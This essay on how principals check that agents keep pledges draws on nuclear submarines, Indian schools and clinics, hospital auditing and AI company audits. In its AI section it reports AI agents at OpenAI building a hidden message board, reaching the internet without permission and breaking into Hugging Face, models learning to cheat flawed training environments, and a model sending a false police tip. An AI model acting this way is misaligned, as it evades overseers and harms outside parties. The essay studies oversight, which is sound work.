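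Rickover also read papers that weren't written for him. Typists then made carbon copies, and every night he took home the pink copies of whatever his staff had typed, including drafts. When his officers protested that they couldn't keep up with all their own teams' drafts, he answered that it was up to them to make sure he didn't know more about their work than they did. A draft can be better evidence than a finished report because it may contain a doubt that someone later took out. Some of that advantage disappears once the writers know who reads the drafts.

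Rickover relied on checks by other people as well as his own reading. At many points in the manufacture of a part, an independent person had to check the work and sign that it was done properly. Specially trained auditors examined every aspect of the programme. Examining boards that answered to the head of the Navy, officers from other naval staffs and Rickover's own staff all inspected the ships' crews, and he reviewed the results. At the school for reactor operators, senior officers each sat in on one instructor's class a week, and civilian consultants from a reactor laboratory dropped in at random.

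A signature is useful only if the person who signed had the power to get the work right. When Rickover took over the electrical section of the Navy's Bureau of Ships, before the Second World War, one man handled design, another production, a third maintenance and a fourth the money. Design mistakes turned up in production and production mistakes in maintenance, so everyone had someone else to blame. Rickover put one person in charge of each area of equipment, from design to upkeep. He also insisted on written records of decisions, so that he could check years later which facts people had considered.

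### How much credit the checks deserve

Rickover told Congress that no naval reactor had ever had an accident. He was reporting on a programme he ran himself, and his claim covered reactors rather than ships. Two American nuclear submarines, the *Thresher* and the *Scorpion*, sank in the 1960s, killing everyone aboard, although investigators did not blame a reactor accident for either loss.

The Navy's accident-free record was still impressive, but it is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Its ships had run for about 1,800 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). If the true risk had been one accident in every 600 reactor-years, the Navy would have had a 5% chance of reaching 1,800 without one. So the record makes a risk much higher than 1 in 600 unlikely, but it can't rule out a risk somewhat below that. With 153 reactors, a risk of 1 in 600 would mean an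 accident about every four years.

It is even harder to say how much of the safety came from checking, because the Navy never ran part of the fleet without Rickover's inspections for comparison. He also chose cautious designs, interviewed every officer who applied, and gave operators a year's training before they joined their first nuclear ship, half of it on a working reactor. Yang notes in *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* that Rickover spent most of his 1979 testimony on selection and training.

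Rickover thought it was a mistake to look for the one method that mattered, because each part of his programme depended on all the others. He recalled an admiral with unreliable ships who asked for a copy of a single procedure, got it, and still had unreliable ships. He may have been right, but the same argument could also be used to defend a useless practice. His interviews of candidates, which were notorious for their insults, are open to that doubt. A submarine officer who greatly admired what Rickover built says in the foreword to Duncan's book that the interviews hardly ever touched on nuclear engineering, and that the candidates Rickover rejected were as good as those he took.

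According to the same officer, many people in the Navy and industry feared and hated Rickover, and those who challenged his authority could lose their jobs. Rickover said that he wanted open disagreement and expected his staff to be able to argue for views they opposed. Both accounts may be accurate, but people who expect to be humiliated for a mistake have a reason to report it late, or not at all. The representatives in the shipyards partly made up for this, because they reported other people's mistakes. Few people could check Rickover himself. According to the foreword, he removed every potential successor and took no account of his own failing powers, until a new Navy secretary replaced him when he was 82.

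### Cameras in village schools

Researchers need a comparison group to learn what a particular check achieves. Seva Mandir, a charity in Rajasthan, India, ran small village schools with one teacher each, so a school closed whenever its teacher was absent. In August 2003 the teachers were absent 44% of the time, even though Seva Mandir scolded the worst offenders and threatened to dismiss them.

*Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2011) describes a trial in which the charity gave cameras to 57 schools chosen at random. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day, and the camera stamped the date and time. A day counted if the two photographs were at least five hours apart and each showed at least eight children. Teachers got 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 rupees for each further day. In 56 comparison schools, teachers got a flat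 1,000 rupees a month and the usual reminder that they could lose their jobs.

To measure the effect independently of the photographs, the researchers had a separate team visit every school once a month without warning. Over 30 months, the team found teachers absent 21% of the time in the camera schools and 42% in the others. Teachers who came to work were just as likely to be teaching in both groups, and after a year pupils in the camera schools scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on tests. The researchers also used the visits to check the photographs. On 1,337 days with both kinds of evidence, the two agreed 80% of the time. A teacher with valid photographs had left in the middle of the day in only 4% of cases.

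The cameras brought both closer monitoring and a new pay rule, and either could have changed the teachers' behaviour. Duflo and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing attendance at the end of one month with attendance at the start of the next. A teacher who had been ill and had worked only five days, with five left in the month, could not get past ten, so coming in earned nothing, although the camera was still recording. On the first day of the next month, the camera was the same, but attendance could again affect pay. Teachers in this position became much more likely to turn up when the month changed, while those who had already passed ten days did not. A statistical model of the teachers' choices also supported the pay explanation. With the bonus set to zero, it predicted about the attendance that the visitors found in the comparison schools.

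So the cameras probably worked because they let the charity pay teachers by the day, though the evidence is indirect because no school had a camera without the new pay rule. The title of an earlier version of the paper, *Monitoring Works* (Duflo and Hanna, 2005), credited monitoring. About half of the original gap remained four years after the scheme began, when attendance was 72% in the camera schools and 61% in the others.

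### Nurses and their exempt days

Seva Mandir then tried a similar scheme, described in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster, 2008), with government nurses in the same district. In an earlier survey, the nurses' village health posts had been closed 56% of the time. Three times a day, nurses had to sign a register fixed to the wall and stamp it with a machine that printed the time. The charity passed the results to the local health administration. A nurse who missed more than half of the monitored days in a month would lose pay for each absence, and would be suspended after a second such month.

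In posts with a single nurse, the charity monitored Mondays, when every nurse was supposed to be in. Researchers again made unannounced visits. From May to October 2006, they found the nurse present on 59% of Mondays in the monitored posts, compared with 30% in the others. From November to the following June, attendance was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were, if anything, more likely to be absent.

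Recorded absences did not rise during this collapse, so anyone who looked only at them would have missed it. The number of "exempt days", on which a nurse was supposedly at a meeting or working in the villages, rose instead. So did the number of days lost to broken machines, some of which looked as if someone had thrown them at a wall. The nurses' supervisors could have rejected the exemptions but approved them. Banerjee and colleagues asked for the supervisors' lists and couldn't get them, but they established that the increase came from field work, which nobody could verify, and not from official meetings.

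The scheme had come from the head of the district, so the health officials could hardly refuse it, but they also had to face the nurses' complaints. Excusing the absences satisfied both sides, and because everyone had followed the rules on paper, the head of the district had no grounds to discipline anybody. Patients put up little resistance. Their numbers had not risen even while the nurses were coming in, perhaps because people had given up on the public system, or because a few good months were not enough to change their habits.

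J-PAL's *Incentives for Nurses in the Public Health Care System in Udaipur, India*, a summary from the research network that ran the study, concludes that incentives soon fail if supervisors have any discretion over applying them. That goes a little too far, since some nurses really were giving vaccinations on the days they missed. The experiments also differed in that most of the single nurses had secure government jobs, whereas the teachers were on yearly contracts with a charity that wanted the scheme to work. But job security can't be the whole explanation, because the scheme also covered extra nurses on yearly contracts, and its effect on them had disappeared by the end too.

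A leader can leave people this discretion and still check how they use it. Counting days present instead of unexcused absences would have revealed the problem within a few months. Someone outside the supervisors' chain of command could also have picked ten exempt days a month at random and asked in the villages whether the nurse had come.

### Hand-washing when an auditor is in sight

Hospitals promise that their staff clean their hands between patients, and usually check by sending someone to the ward to watch. People often behave better when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. Srigley, Furness and colleagues (2014), in *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, measured it with an electronic system that recorded each time staff used a soap or gel dispenser. Over eight months on two transplant wards, staff cleaned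 their hands about three times as often in corridors where they could see an auditor as when no auditor was visible.

The auditors' presence is a likelier cause of the increase than a coincidence of arriving at busy times, because the increase came after they arrived and only where staff could see them. Hand-washing tripled, but compliance may not have, because a dispenser doesn't record how often someone should have washed and didn't.

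A later study in a Brazilian intensive care unit came closer to measuring compliance, using sensors that detected occasions for hand washing as well as the washing itself. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* reports a rate of 40% with no observer present. When an observer was present, the sensors recorded 71% and the observer 65%. The observer's count was reasonably accurate, but staff washed more often than usual during the observation. If auditors are on a ward for 2% of the time, the true rate for the month is about 41%, yet the hospital may report 65% in good faith.

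The improvement is also short-lived, according to *Out of sight, out of mind* (Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski, 2020), which compared electronic records with auditors' visits. Some of the improvement may be innocent, since seeing an auditor reminds busy people of something they meant to do, but some of it is organised. In interviews for *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation*, hospital staff described a nurse who would go and warn the team on its rounds when auditors walked in. One hospital used students as auditors, and staff took about a month to recognise them.

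Observers can hide their purpose for a while. *Effect of Frequency of Changing Point-of-Use Reminder Signs* describes a trial in which observers used a cover story and stayed for no more than 15 minutes, because hand-washing tends to increase after that. An expert review, *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting*, lists low initial compliance and ease of complying among the things that influence how much being watched changes behaviour. People can start washing their hands as soon as an auditor appears, but a surgeon can't become more skilful that quickly, so watching an operation may give a fairer picture of skill than of routine behaviour.

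### Surgical checklists in Ontario

In 2009 a study for the World Health Organization reported that a 19-item checklist had cut deaths after surgery from 1.5% to 0.8%. Surgical teams use the list to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation. Hospitals around the world adopted it, and from July 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. From then on, they reported using one in at least 98% of operations.

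Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared surgical outcomes at 101 hospitals during three months before and three months after each hospital introduced a checklist. Each period included more than 100,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

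One explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Each hospital usually had a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, who decided whether the team had completed the list. Lucian Leape, a patient-safety expert at Harvard, thought universal compliance implausible, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* (2014). Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a mandatory list in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients whose lists were complete. But teams may skip the list in the most desperate emergencies, so patients with complete lists might have been more likely to survive anyway.

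The checklist may also do less than the first study suggested, because that study had no comparison group and the staff knew that researchers were watching them. Or the checklist may need training, and Ontario did not require any standard training. In a randomised trial at two Norwegian hospitals, published by Arvid Haugen and colleagues in 2015, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% with the checklist, though the fall in deaths was not statistically significant. This suggests that a checklist can help when a hospital introduces it carefully.

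The Ontario result doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It is statistically consistent with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the observed difference was real, it came to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The study does show that hospitals could report almost perfect compliance without seeing the dramatic improvement people expected.

### Choosing what to watch and when

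Reading reports takes much less effort than watching the work, so leaders will always do more of it. They can use a few observations to judge how far to trust the reports. Suppose a hospital reports complete checklists for 98% of operations, but an observer attends 50 randomly chosen operations and sees the team complete the list in only 30. The true figure is probably between 46% and 72%, far below the reported one, and it could be lower still if teams completed the list more often because they were being watched.

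As with the camp's swabs, staff should know that checks will happen but not on which day. Announced visits are still useful for training and for showing what good work looks like. Keeping the whole programme secret gives more accurate results for a few weeks, but then staff find out and start to wonder whether other things are being kept from them.

Serious failures are often too rare for a leader to measure only results. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, a researcher would need roughly 290,000 operations before the change and as many after it. All of Ontario's hospitals together didn't perform that many in the study. The median hospital performed about 650 in three months, so it would need more than a century on each side of the change. A leader therefore usually has to check actions, and should look for evidence elsewhere that those actions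 produce the result. In the Indian schools, where researchers could measure both, attendance and test scores rose together. At the health posts, attendance rose for a while but the number of patients didn't.

Staff also learn quickly whether anything happens after a bad finding. Teachers automatically lost a small sum, 50 rupees, for each missed day above the minimum. Nurses faced no penalty until they had missed half the monitored days, when a supervisor who worked with them every week would have to cut their pay and suspend them. Small penalties set by a formula are probably easier to keep up than severe ones that a boss must be willing to impose. But when the formula relies on records that staff write themselves, they have a financial reason to falsify them, so the leader needs an independent count like the researchers' monthly visits.

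### Where checking displaces judgement

Every check measures something narrower than the work. Some teachers complained that a day didn't count even if they had been at school for four hours and 55 minutes. The stamping machine produced the same record for a nurse who spent Monday vaccinating children in a distant village as for one who stayed at home. If leaders reward only what the check records, conscientious staff learn to give up the useful work it misses. They may also do less work beyond what is required, as in the experiments on the hidden costs of control.

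Although Rickover demanded that reactor operators comply strictly with detailed procedures, he complained in 1979 that the government had more "managers and checkers" than people doing the work. He also had the school teach operators the theory, so that they would know the reason for each step. His headquarters staff, by contrast, had no formal job descriptions and could go to anyone for help. The difference is sensible because nobody can write a procedure for designing the next reactor, whereas engineers can work out in advance the right way to shut one down, and an operator who improvises may do irreversible damage.

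Leaders can still check work of that sort by asking for the reasoning. Rickover wanted important issues in writing because weak arguments that pass in conversation are easier to spot on paper. A leader can give the written argument to a colleague who has no stake in the answer and ask for the best case against it, but leave the decision to the person who knows the work. In the camp kitchen, the director might insist that a cook read and sign for the label on every delivery, but leave the menu to the cooks. If a cook sends back a crate with an ambiguous label and lunch is half an hour late, the director should ask why it was late before marking anyone down.

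## Checking staff inside AI companies

Suppose an AI company promises not to release any model until its risk tests are complete. The chief executive signs the promise, but keeping it depends on dozens of other people, most of whom are working towards a launch date. A director who asks whether the team finished the tests will probably get a secondhand "yes". An internal auditor, an employee whose job is to check colleagues' work, can get a better answer by following each model from the test plan to its first user.

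### From the test plan to the first user

The auditor first has to know what the promise covers. "Released" could mean open to the public, or also include a preview for fifty business customers or access for contractors who rate the model's answers. "Complete" could mean that every planned test has run, or that someone has also read the results. The company should write down its definitions early, because people under pressure to launch will be tempted to choose the loosest ones.

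Job titles vary, but at most companies the work would pass through hands like these:

| Who acts | What they do | Record they leave | What the auditor checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Officer in charge of the safety framework | Lists the tests the model needs | Dated test plan | Whether it includes every test the framework requires |
| Evaluation engineers | Run the tests | Raw logs, with the model's digital fingerprint | Whether a recount gives the same score, and whether anyone left out a bad run |
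| Head of testing | Writes up the results | The report and its drafts | Whether the final version omits a warning that was in a draft |
| Executive in charge of the launch | Approves the release | Signed and dated approval | Whether the approval came after the report |
| Deployment engineers | Open the model to users | Server logs | When the first outside request arrived, and whether the fingerprint matches the tested model |

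The auditor should start with the server logs and, for each model in them, look for its release approval, test report and raw test results. A model released without testing may not be on the safety team's list of releases, but the servers will have recorded its answers to users.

Suppose the company deployed 40 model versions last year and ran 30 tests on each. The auditor can quickly compare all 40 dates and fingerprints, but recounting 1,200 test results takes much longer. A random sample of 60 would probably reveal errors if they were common, but if only one result were wrong, the sample would have just a 5% chance of including it. That result might be the one that should have stopped a launch. The auditor should therefore recount every result that came close to a danger threshold and sample the rest. Even simple sums are worth redoing. For example, METR found that Anthropic had counted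 a missing survey answer as a "no".

Suppose that one fingerprint doesn't match. The engineers explain that they trained the model for three more days after the tests, to make it more polite, and thought the change too small to mention. They may be right about the risk, but the company still released a model that it hadn't tested, and nobody responsible for the pledge knew. A reminder to staff might help for a few months. A more reliable fix would be to set the servers to reject any model whose fingerprint isn't on the list of tested ones.

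### Exceptions that need a signature

Sometimes there is a good reason to depart from the plan, for example if a test breaks or customers need an urgent security fix. The company should require a signature for a few kinds of exception:

- dropping or replacing a required test;
- changing a model after its tests;
- giving anyone access before the tests are complete;
- switching off a safeguard;
- carrying on after an alarm.

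The person who signs an exception should not be responsible for the launch date, and should give a reason for the exception and the date it ends. Stopping a test or a launch should never need a signature.

The auditor should count the exceptions every month as well as read them. The Indian nurses' attendance collapsed while their recorded absences stayed flat, because supervisors kept approving exempt days. A release process could fail in the same way if all the forms were in order but half the tests had been postponed.

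### Officers, committees and internal reviewers

Anthropic has published much of its own system. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes sure staff carry out the policy. The officer approves decisions about training and releasing models, interprets unclear rules and receives reports of non-compliance. The officer and the chief executive also approve the company's risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable, normally see a report only after it has been approved. But they have to approve the report themselves if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

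An officer with all these duties might have to investigate a complaint about a launch that the same officer approved. Anthropic partly deals with this by letting staff report to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member. It also promises regular internal reviews and, about once a year, an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The outside review covers only whether staff took the required steps, so it could find that they fully complied even if the procedures don't work.

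At least 200 Anthropic employees receive each final risk report without redactions. This check takes little effort and is useful if employees feel free to object, since many of them know the work and could spot a false claim. In April 2026, Anthropic also asked its internal Stress-Testing Team to comment on the redactions in a report about its model Claude Mythos Preview.

For its August report, Anthropic also tried an AI reviewer. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that, after 24 minutes, the model called the draft largely faithful but judged one section more reassuring than the full record supported. The model also thought Anthropic could have described,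 in general terms, an important incident that the company had removed altogether. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. An AI reviewer can review far more material than a human auditor, but it shouldn't be the final check on a report about models like itself.

*OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) reports that OpenAI put its chief executive, Sam Altman, in charge of the Safety and Security Committee it announced in May 2024. Altman would have been judging decisions that he had made or approved. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI turned it into an independent board committee with the power to delay a release. A board committee like the one the White House accord calls for can easily end up reading only what executives send it. It should meet the head of internal audit without executives present, and have someone trace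 the raw records of a few releases it picks each year.

### Lapses that companies have disclosed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework and reported other lapses besides the tests that finished three days late. It had replaced the tasks in one test without updating the policy, and in one area its tests were not designed to establish a safety margin that the policy mentioned. Some tests also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as asking it to reason step by step or letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. A test without these techniques can miss a dangerous ability even when records show that it ran on time, and an auditor would need a specialist to notice that they were missing. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, but concluded that it needed to track compliance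 better.

The lapses it disclosed in 2026 were larger. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so an auditor who sampled the filters' logs would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the number of requests the servers answered with the number the filters examined would have worked better, because a gap of millions would show that some requests were bypassing the filters.

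Anthropic then had a Claude model read everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, but all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to find the model's weaknesses. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the deliberate attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still changed its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said it was now more likely that similar gaps existed. That is sensible, because a gap that lasts eleven months suggests weaknesses in the company's checks as well as its filters.

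In other cases, a check worked but people overruled it. AI models learn partly by practising tasks in training environments, and a badly built environment can teach a model to cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged some flawed environments but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. By spring 2026, engineers were building environments faster than the company could vet them. In April, Anthropic froze changes for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using and reinstated them only after staff had fixed them.

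A back-check can show how often reviewers wrongly dismiss an alarm. Suppose they dismiss 900 alarms in a month, and a second person rereads 50 of those at random and finds that five were real. The best estimate is that reviewers dismissed 90 real alarms, though with such a small sample the number could be from about 30 to 200.

At OpenAI, a warning didn't reach the people who needed it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May 2026 an internal team saw an AI agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June responders traced a monitoring tool's alarm to the message board, but on-call staff let the evaluation continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The leaders who dealt with an outage on 5 July didn't know about the board. Their team unintentionally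 wiped it when they rebuilt the affected system, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had made a new board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. On 19 July OpenAI discovered what they were doing. It has since admitted that early signs "could have triggered an earlier response" (ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*).

For every incident, a board should ask when it began, when anyone first noticed it, and when someone with the power to stop it understood what was happening. If OpenAI's board had asked only whether anyone had noticed the agents' behaviour, the answer would have been yes, even though the company didn't uncover the break-in until about seven weeks after someone noticed. The office of Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, has asked Anthropic in a letter whether anyone there or at the security firm Irregular saw unusual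 activity in their test environments before 23 July. The letter also points out that Anthropic's previous reply did not address the question.

Slow detection can do harm even when the original mistake is small. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, and Fortune reported in October that the police called the delay "unacceptable". The police had marked the tip as spam, but if detectives had believed it, they could have spent those two months on a false lead. Delay also gives the underlying fault time to cause more mistakes. If it causes one a week, a company that reviews all its transcripts weekly will have one or two to deal with, while a company that takes two months will have eight or nine.

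Before the summer, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, and only after the evaluations had run. It has since built a monitor that can block an attempted escape, end the task and alert a person. After finding the false tip and similar incidents, it also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

### Staff as sources

An engineer who skips a test knows about it long before an auditor arrives, and nearby colleagues may know too. Tips can also reveal problems that no monitor was looking for. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to contractors who had obtained a key to models they weren't supposed to use. According to The Next Web, the company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the access route had been open for several weeks.

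People are more likely to speak up if they can do so safely. OpenAI's board briefly removed Altman in 2023 and had his conduct investigated, but employees reportedly had no confidential way to give the investigators information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for better protection. Their requests, listed in Sherry's *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, included an anonymous way to reach boards and regulators and an end to agreements that stop former staff from criticising a company.

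Anthropic lets staff report a suspected breach of its policy anonymously or by name. It promises to investigate, protect those who report from retaliation, and update the board every quarter on all reports, including those it couldn't substantiate. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a breach. This should bring in more information, because people often notice something odd without being sure that it breaks a rule.

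Anonymity offers little protection to an employee who reports a skipped test if only four people knew about it. An auditor can add some protection by privately interviewing everyone who worked on a launch, whether or not anyone has complained, so that managers can't tell who spoke up by looking at who was interviewed.

California's SB 53 law made some of these protections compulsory in January 2026. Frontier developers may not silence or punish covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Because the law also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, reporting a breach of a framework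 can qualify for protection.

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so it may not cover a contractor, or a deployment engineer who sees an untested model being released. (California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report lawbreaking, but breaking a promise isn't always illegal.) It also doesn't protect someone who takes the same information to a journalist or an outside evaluator.

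### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI fired three safety researchers after an internal investigation that, it says, found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the breach went beyond what the researchers had described in public, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. According to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher.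 Its security staff asked to see their phones and found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to that person to disappear. The company said it hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, and that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt. Greenblatt denies passing confidential information to reporters. Korbak, who was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, says the company told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think (The Indian Express' *OpenAI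 defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI almost a year earlier to remove that access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says the access itself wasn't the problem.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published what its investigators found, and the accounts of the dismissal meetings come from the people dismissed. A company is entitled to protect its designs, and safety researchers can leak secrets like anyone else. But disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, since many careful people use them for ordinary conversations.

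SB 53 might not settle the question either. It could protect the three for raising concerns inside OpenAI about designs that would make models harder to monitor, if those concerns amounted to a specific and substantial danger. It doesn't protect conversations with METR or Greenblatt.

The dismissals may make other employees more cautious, whatever the reason for them. In their open letter, the three wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. That is also hard for outsiders to verify, but if employees don't know which rule the researchers broke, their only sure way to stay safe is to avoid outside evaluators altogether. Korbak wants clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. These would help OpenAI too, because it could then point to the rule that someone had broken. When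 a company dismisses people who check its safety work, it should also give them written reasons and let an independent person read the investigators' evidence. That person could say publicly whether the evidence supported the stated reason, without revealing secrets.

### Independence, paperwork and close calls

An internal audit team works for the executives whose company it checks. This weakness matters most when a finding would delay a launch that the chief executive wants. The board committee can reduce the pressure on the team by appointing the head of internal audit, setting that person's pay and reserving the right to dismiss them. The outside auditor can then repeat a sample of the team's work.

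Even so, internal auditors depend on the company for their careers and often their shares, and the public hears only the company's account of what they found. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, similarly describes Anthropic's risk reports as valuable but still largely based on self-reporting.

Others object that heavy procedure gets in the way of safety work. The person who led the writing of Anthropic's current policy says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety efforts. The late tests of 2024 are a small example. Anthropic says its staff used the three extra days to improve the tests, so a manager who looked only at the deadline would have preferred worse tests done on time. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it won't follow.

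These are good reasons to prune procedures, but a company could use them to drop any rule that slows it down. Before removing a check, the company should review what the check has found and test whether it catches a few planted faults. Computers can also collect much of the evidence without adding to anyone's workload, by recording times and fingerprints automatically. A form on which an engineer confirms that the tests are complete is more likely to end up like Ontario's surgical checklists, which hospitals reported using almost every time without a clear fall in deaths.

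Researchers have looked for better habits in high-reliability organisations, such as nuclear power plants and aircraft carriers, which do dangerous work with few accidents. *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a set of rough notes on this research, describes how these organisations pay close attention to small failures and treat a close call as a sign that something is wrong rather than as proof that the system works. By that standard, the June alarm at OpenAI should have led to an investigation even though nobody had yet reported any harm.

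According to the notes, some of this may not carry over to AI. A mistake in a reactor's control room is usually noticed quickly, whereas a flaw in an AI model may stay hidden for months. Leaving decisions to whoever knows most about the problem also needs care, because the best designer of AI models may not be good at thinking about how models could go wrong. The book that the notes draw on recommends changes to an organisation's culture, but the notes say it is unclear whether anyone has tested them.

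AI companies can partly make up for the slow feedback by running drills. A company could let every employee pause a test or a launch, as some industries let workers stop dangerous work, and then stage an alarm in the week before a release. It would soon learn whether on-call staff pause the launch, how long the news takes to reach the board committee, and whether anyone complains about the delay.

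## Acting on a broken pledge

Suppose the laboratory reports peanut on the camp's kitchen counter. One positive swab is weaker evidence than it looks, though the parents will want to act at once. As before, the kitchen uses the sauce in 5% of weeks, the swab detects it half the time, and one honest week in ten produces a false alarm. Out of 1,000 tests, 25 would correctly find peanut and 95 would be false alarms, so the chance that the kitchen broke its promise is only about 21%. A second positive result from an independent swab would raise it to 57%.

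The parents can send packed lunches in the meantime, since that costs little and they can stop at any time. They should wait to impose penalties until they know more.

### From a finding to a remedy

A principal who receives a bad finding can take six steps:

1. Show the agent the evidence and ask for an answer by a fixed date. The peanut may have come from a counsellor's snack, and the director may be able to prove it.
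2. Decide whether the agent kept the pledge, broke it or worded it too ambiguously to tell, and write down the reasons.
3. Require a remedy that fits the cause. New pans won't help if a cook ignored the rule, and a reprimand won't help if the baker's ovens are contaminated.
4. Check again, on a day the agent doesn't choose.
5. Publish the finding together with the agent's answer, so that everyone who relied on the pledge can judge both.
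6. Escalate if the agent refuses the remedy or the second check fails.

Ambiguous pledges cause the most trouble. When a contract has two reasonable meanings, courts often choose the one less favorable to the party that wrote it, because that party could have been clearer. A principal can treat a pledge the same way, but should be slower to punish an agent who followed a sensible reading in good faith. In that case, the remedy is to rewrite the pledge. If an agent later explains what the words meant, the explanation should apply only to conduct from the day the agent gives it.

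*Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, proposed a widely used model for escalating enforcement. A regulator starts with persuasion and moves on to warnings, fines and finally the loss of a licence only if the firm keeps breaking the rules. The mild steps work because the firm knows that harsher ones can follow. An AI company's board could do something similar by first ordering staff to run a missing test, then blocking the next launch until an outside evaluator has confirmed the result, and then cutting the responsible executive's pay. It should skip the milder steps if someone hid the breach or the danger is severe.

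### Responsible Care without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's reputation was already falling, and the share of the public that viewed it favourably dropped from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which all of its roughly 180 members had to adopt.

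*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how it worked. Six codes listed more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Each member assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outside party had to verify the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

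King and Lenox compared members' plants with other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using emissions the plants reported to the government. Members did not clean up faster than the others, and there was some evidence that they were slower. Companies that polluted more were also more likely to belong. King and Lenox would expect this of a programme without sanctions, because a badly run company can join to look like the well-run ones. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later examined the years 1988 to 2001 and estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants owned by non-members.

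The same pair found that the programme worked much better for safety, making accidents at members' plants about two-thirds less likely. None of these studies could assign companies to the programme at random, so the exact figures deserve some caution. But the contrast makes sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies may keep a pledge without the threat of punishment if doing so serves their own interests. An AI company, for example, has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its models, but less reason to delay a profitable launch for a slow test.

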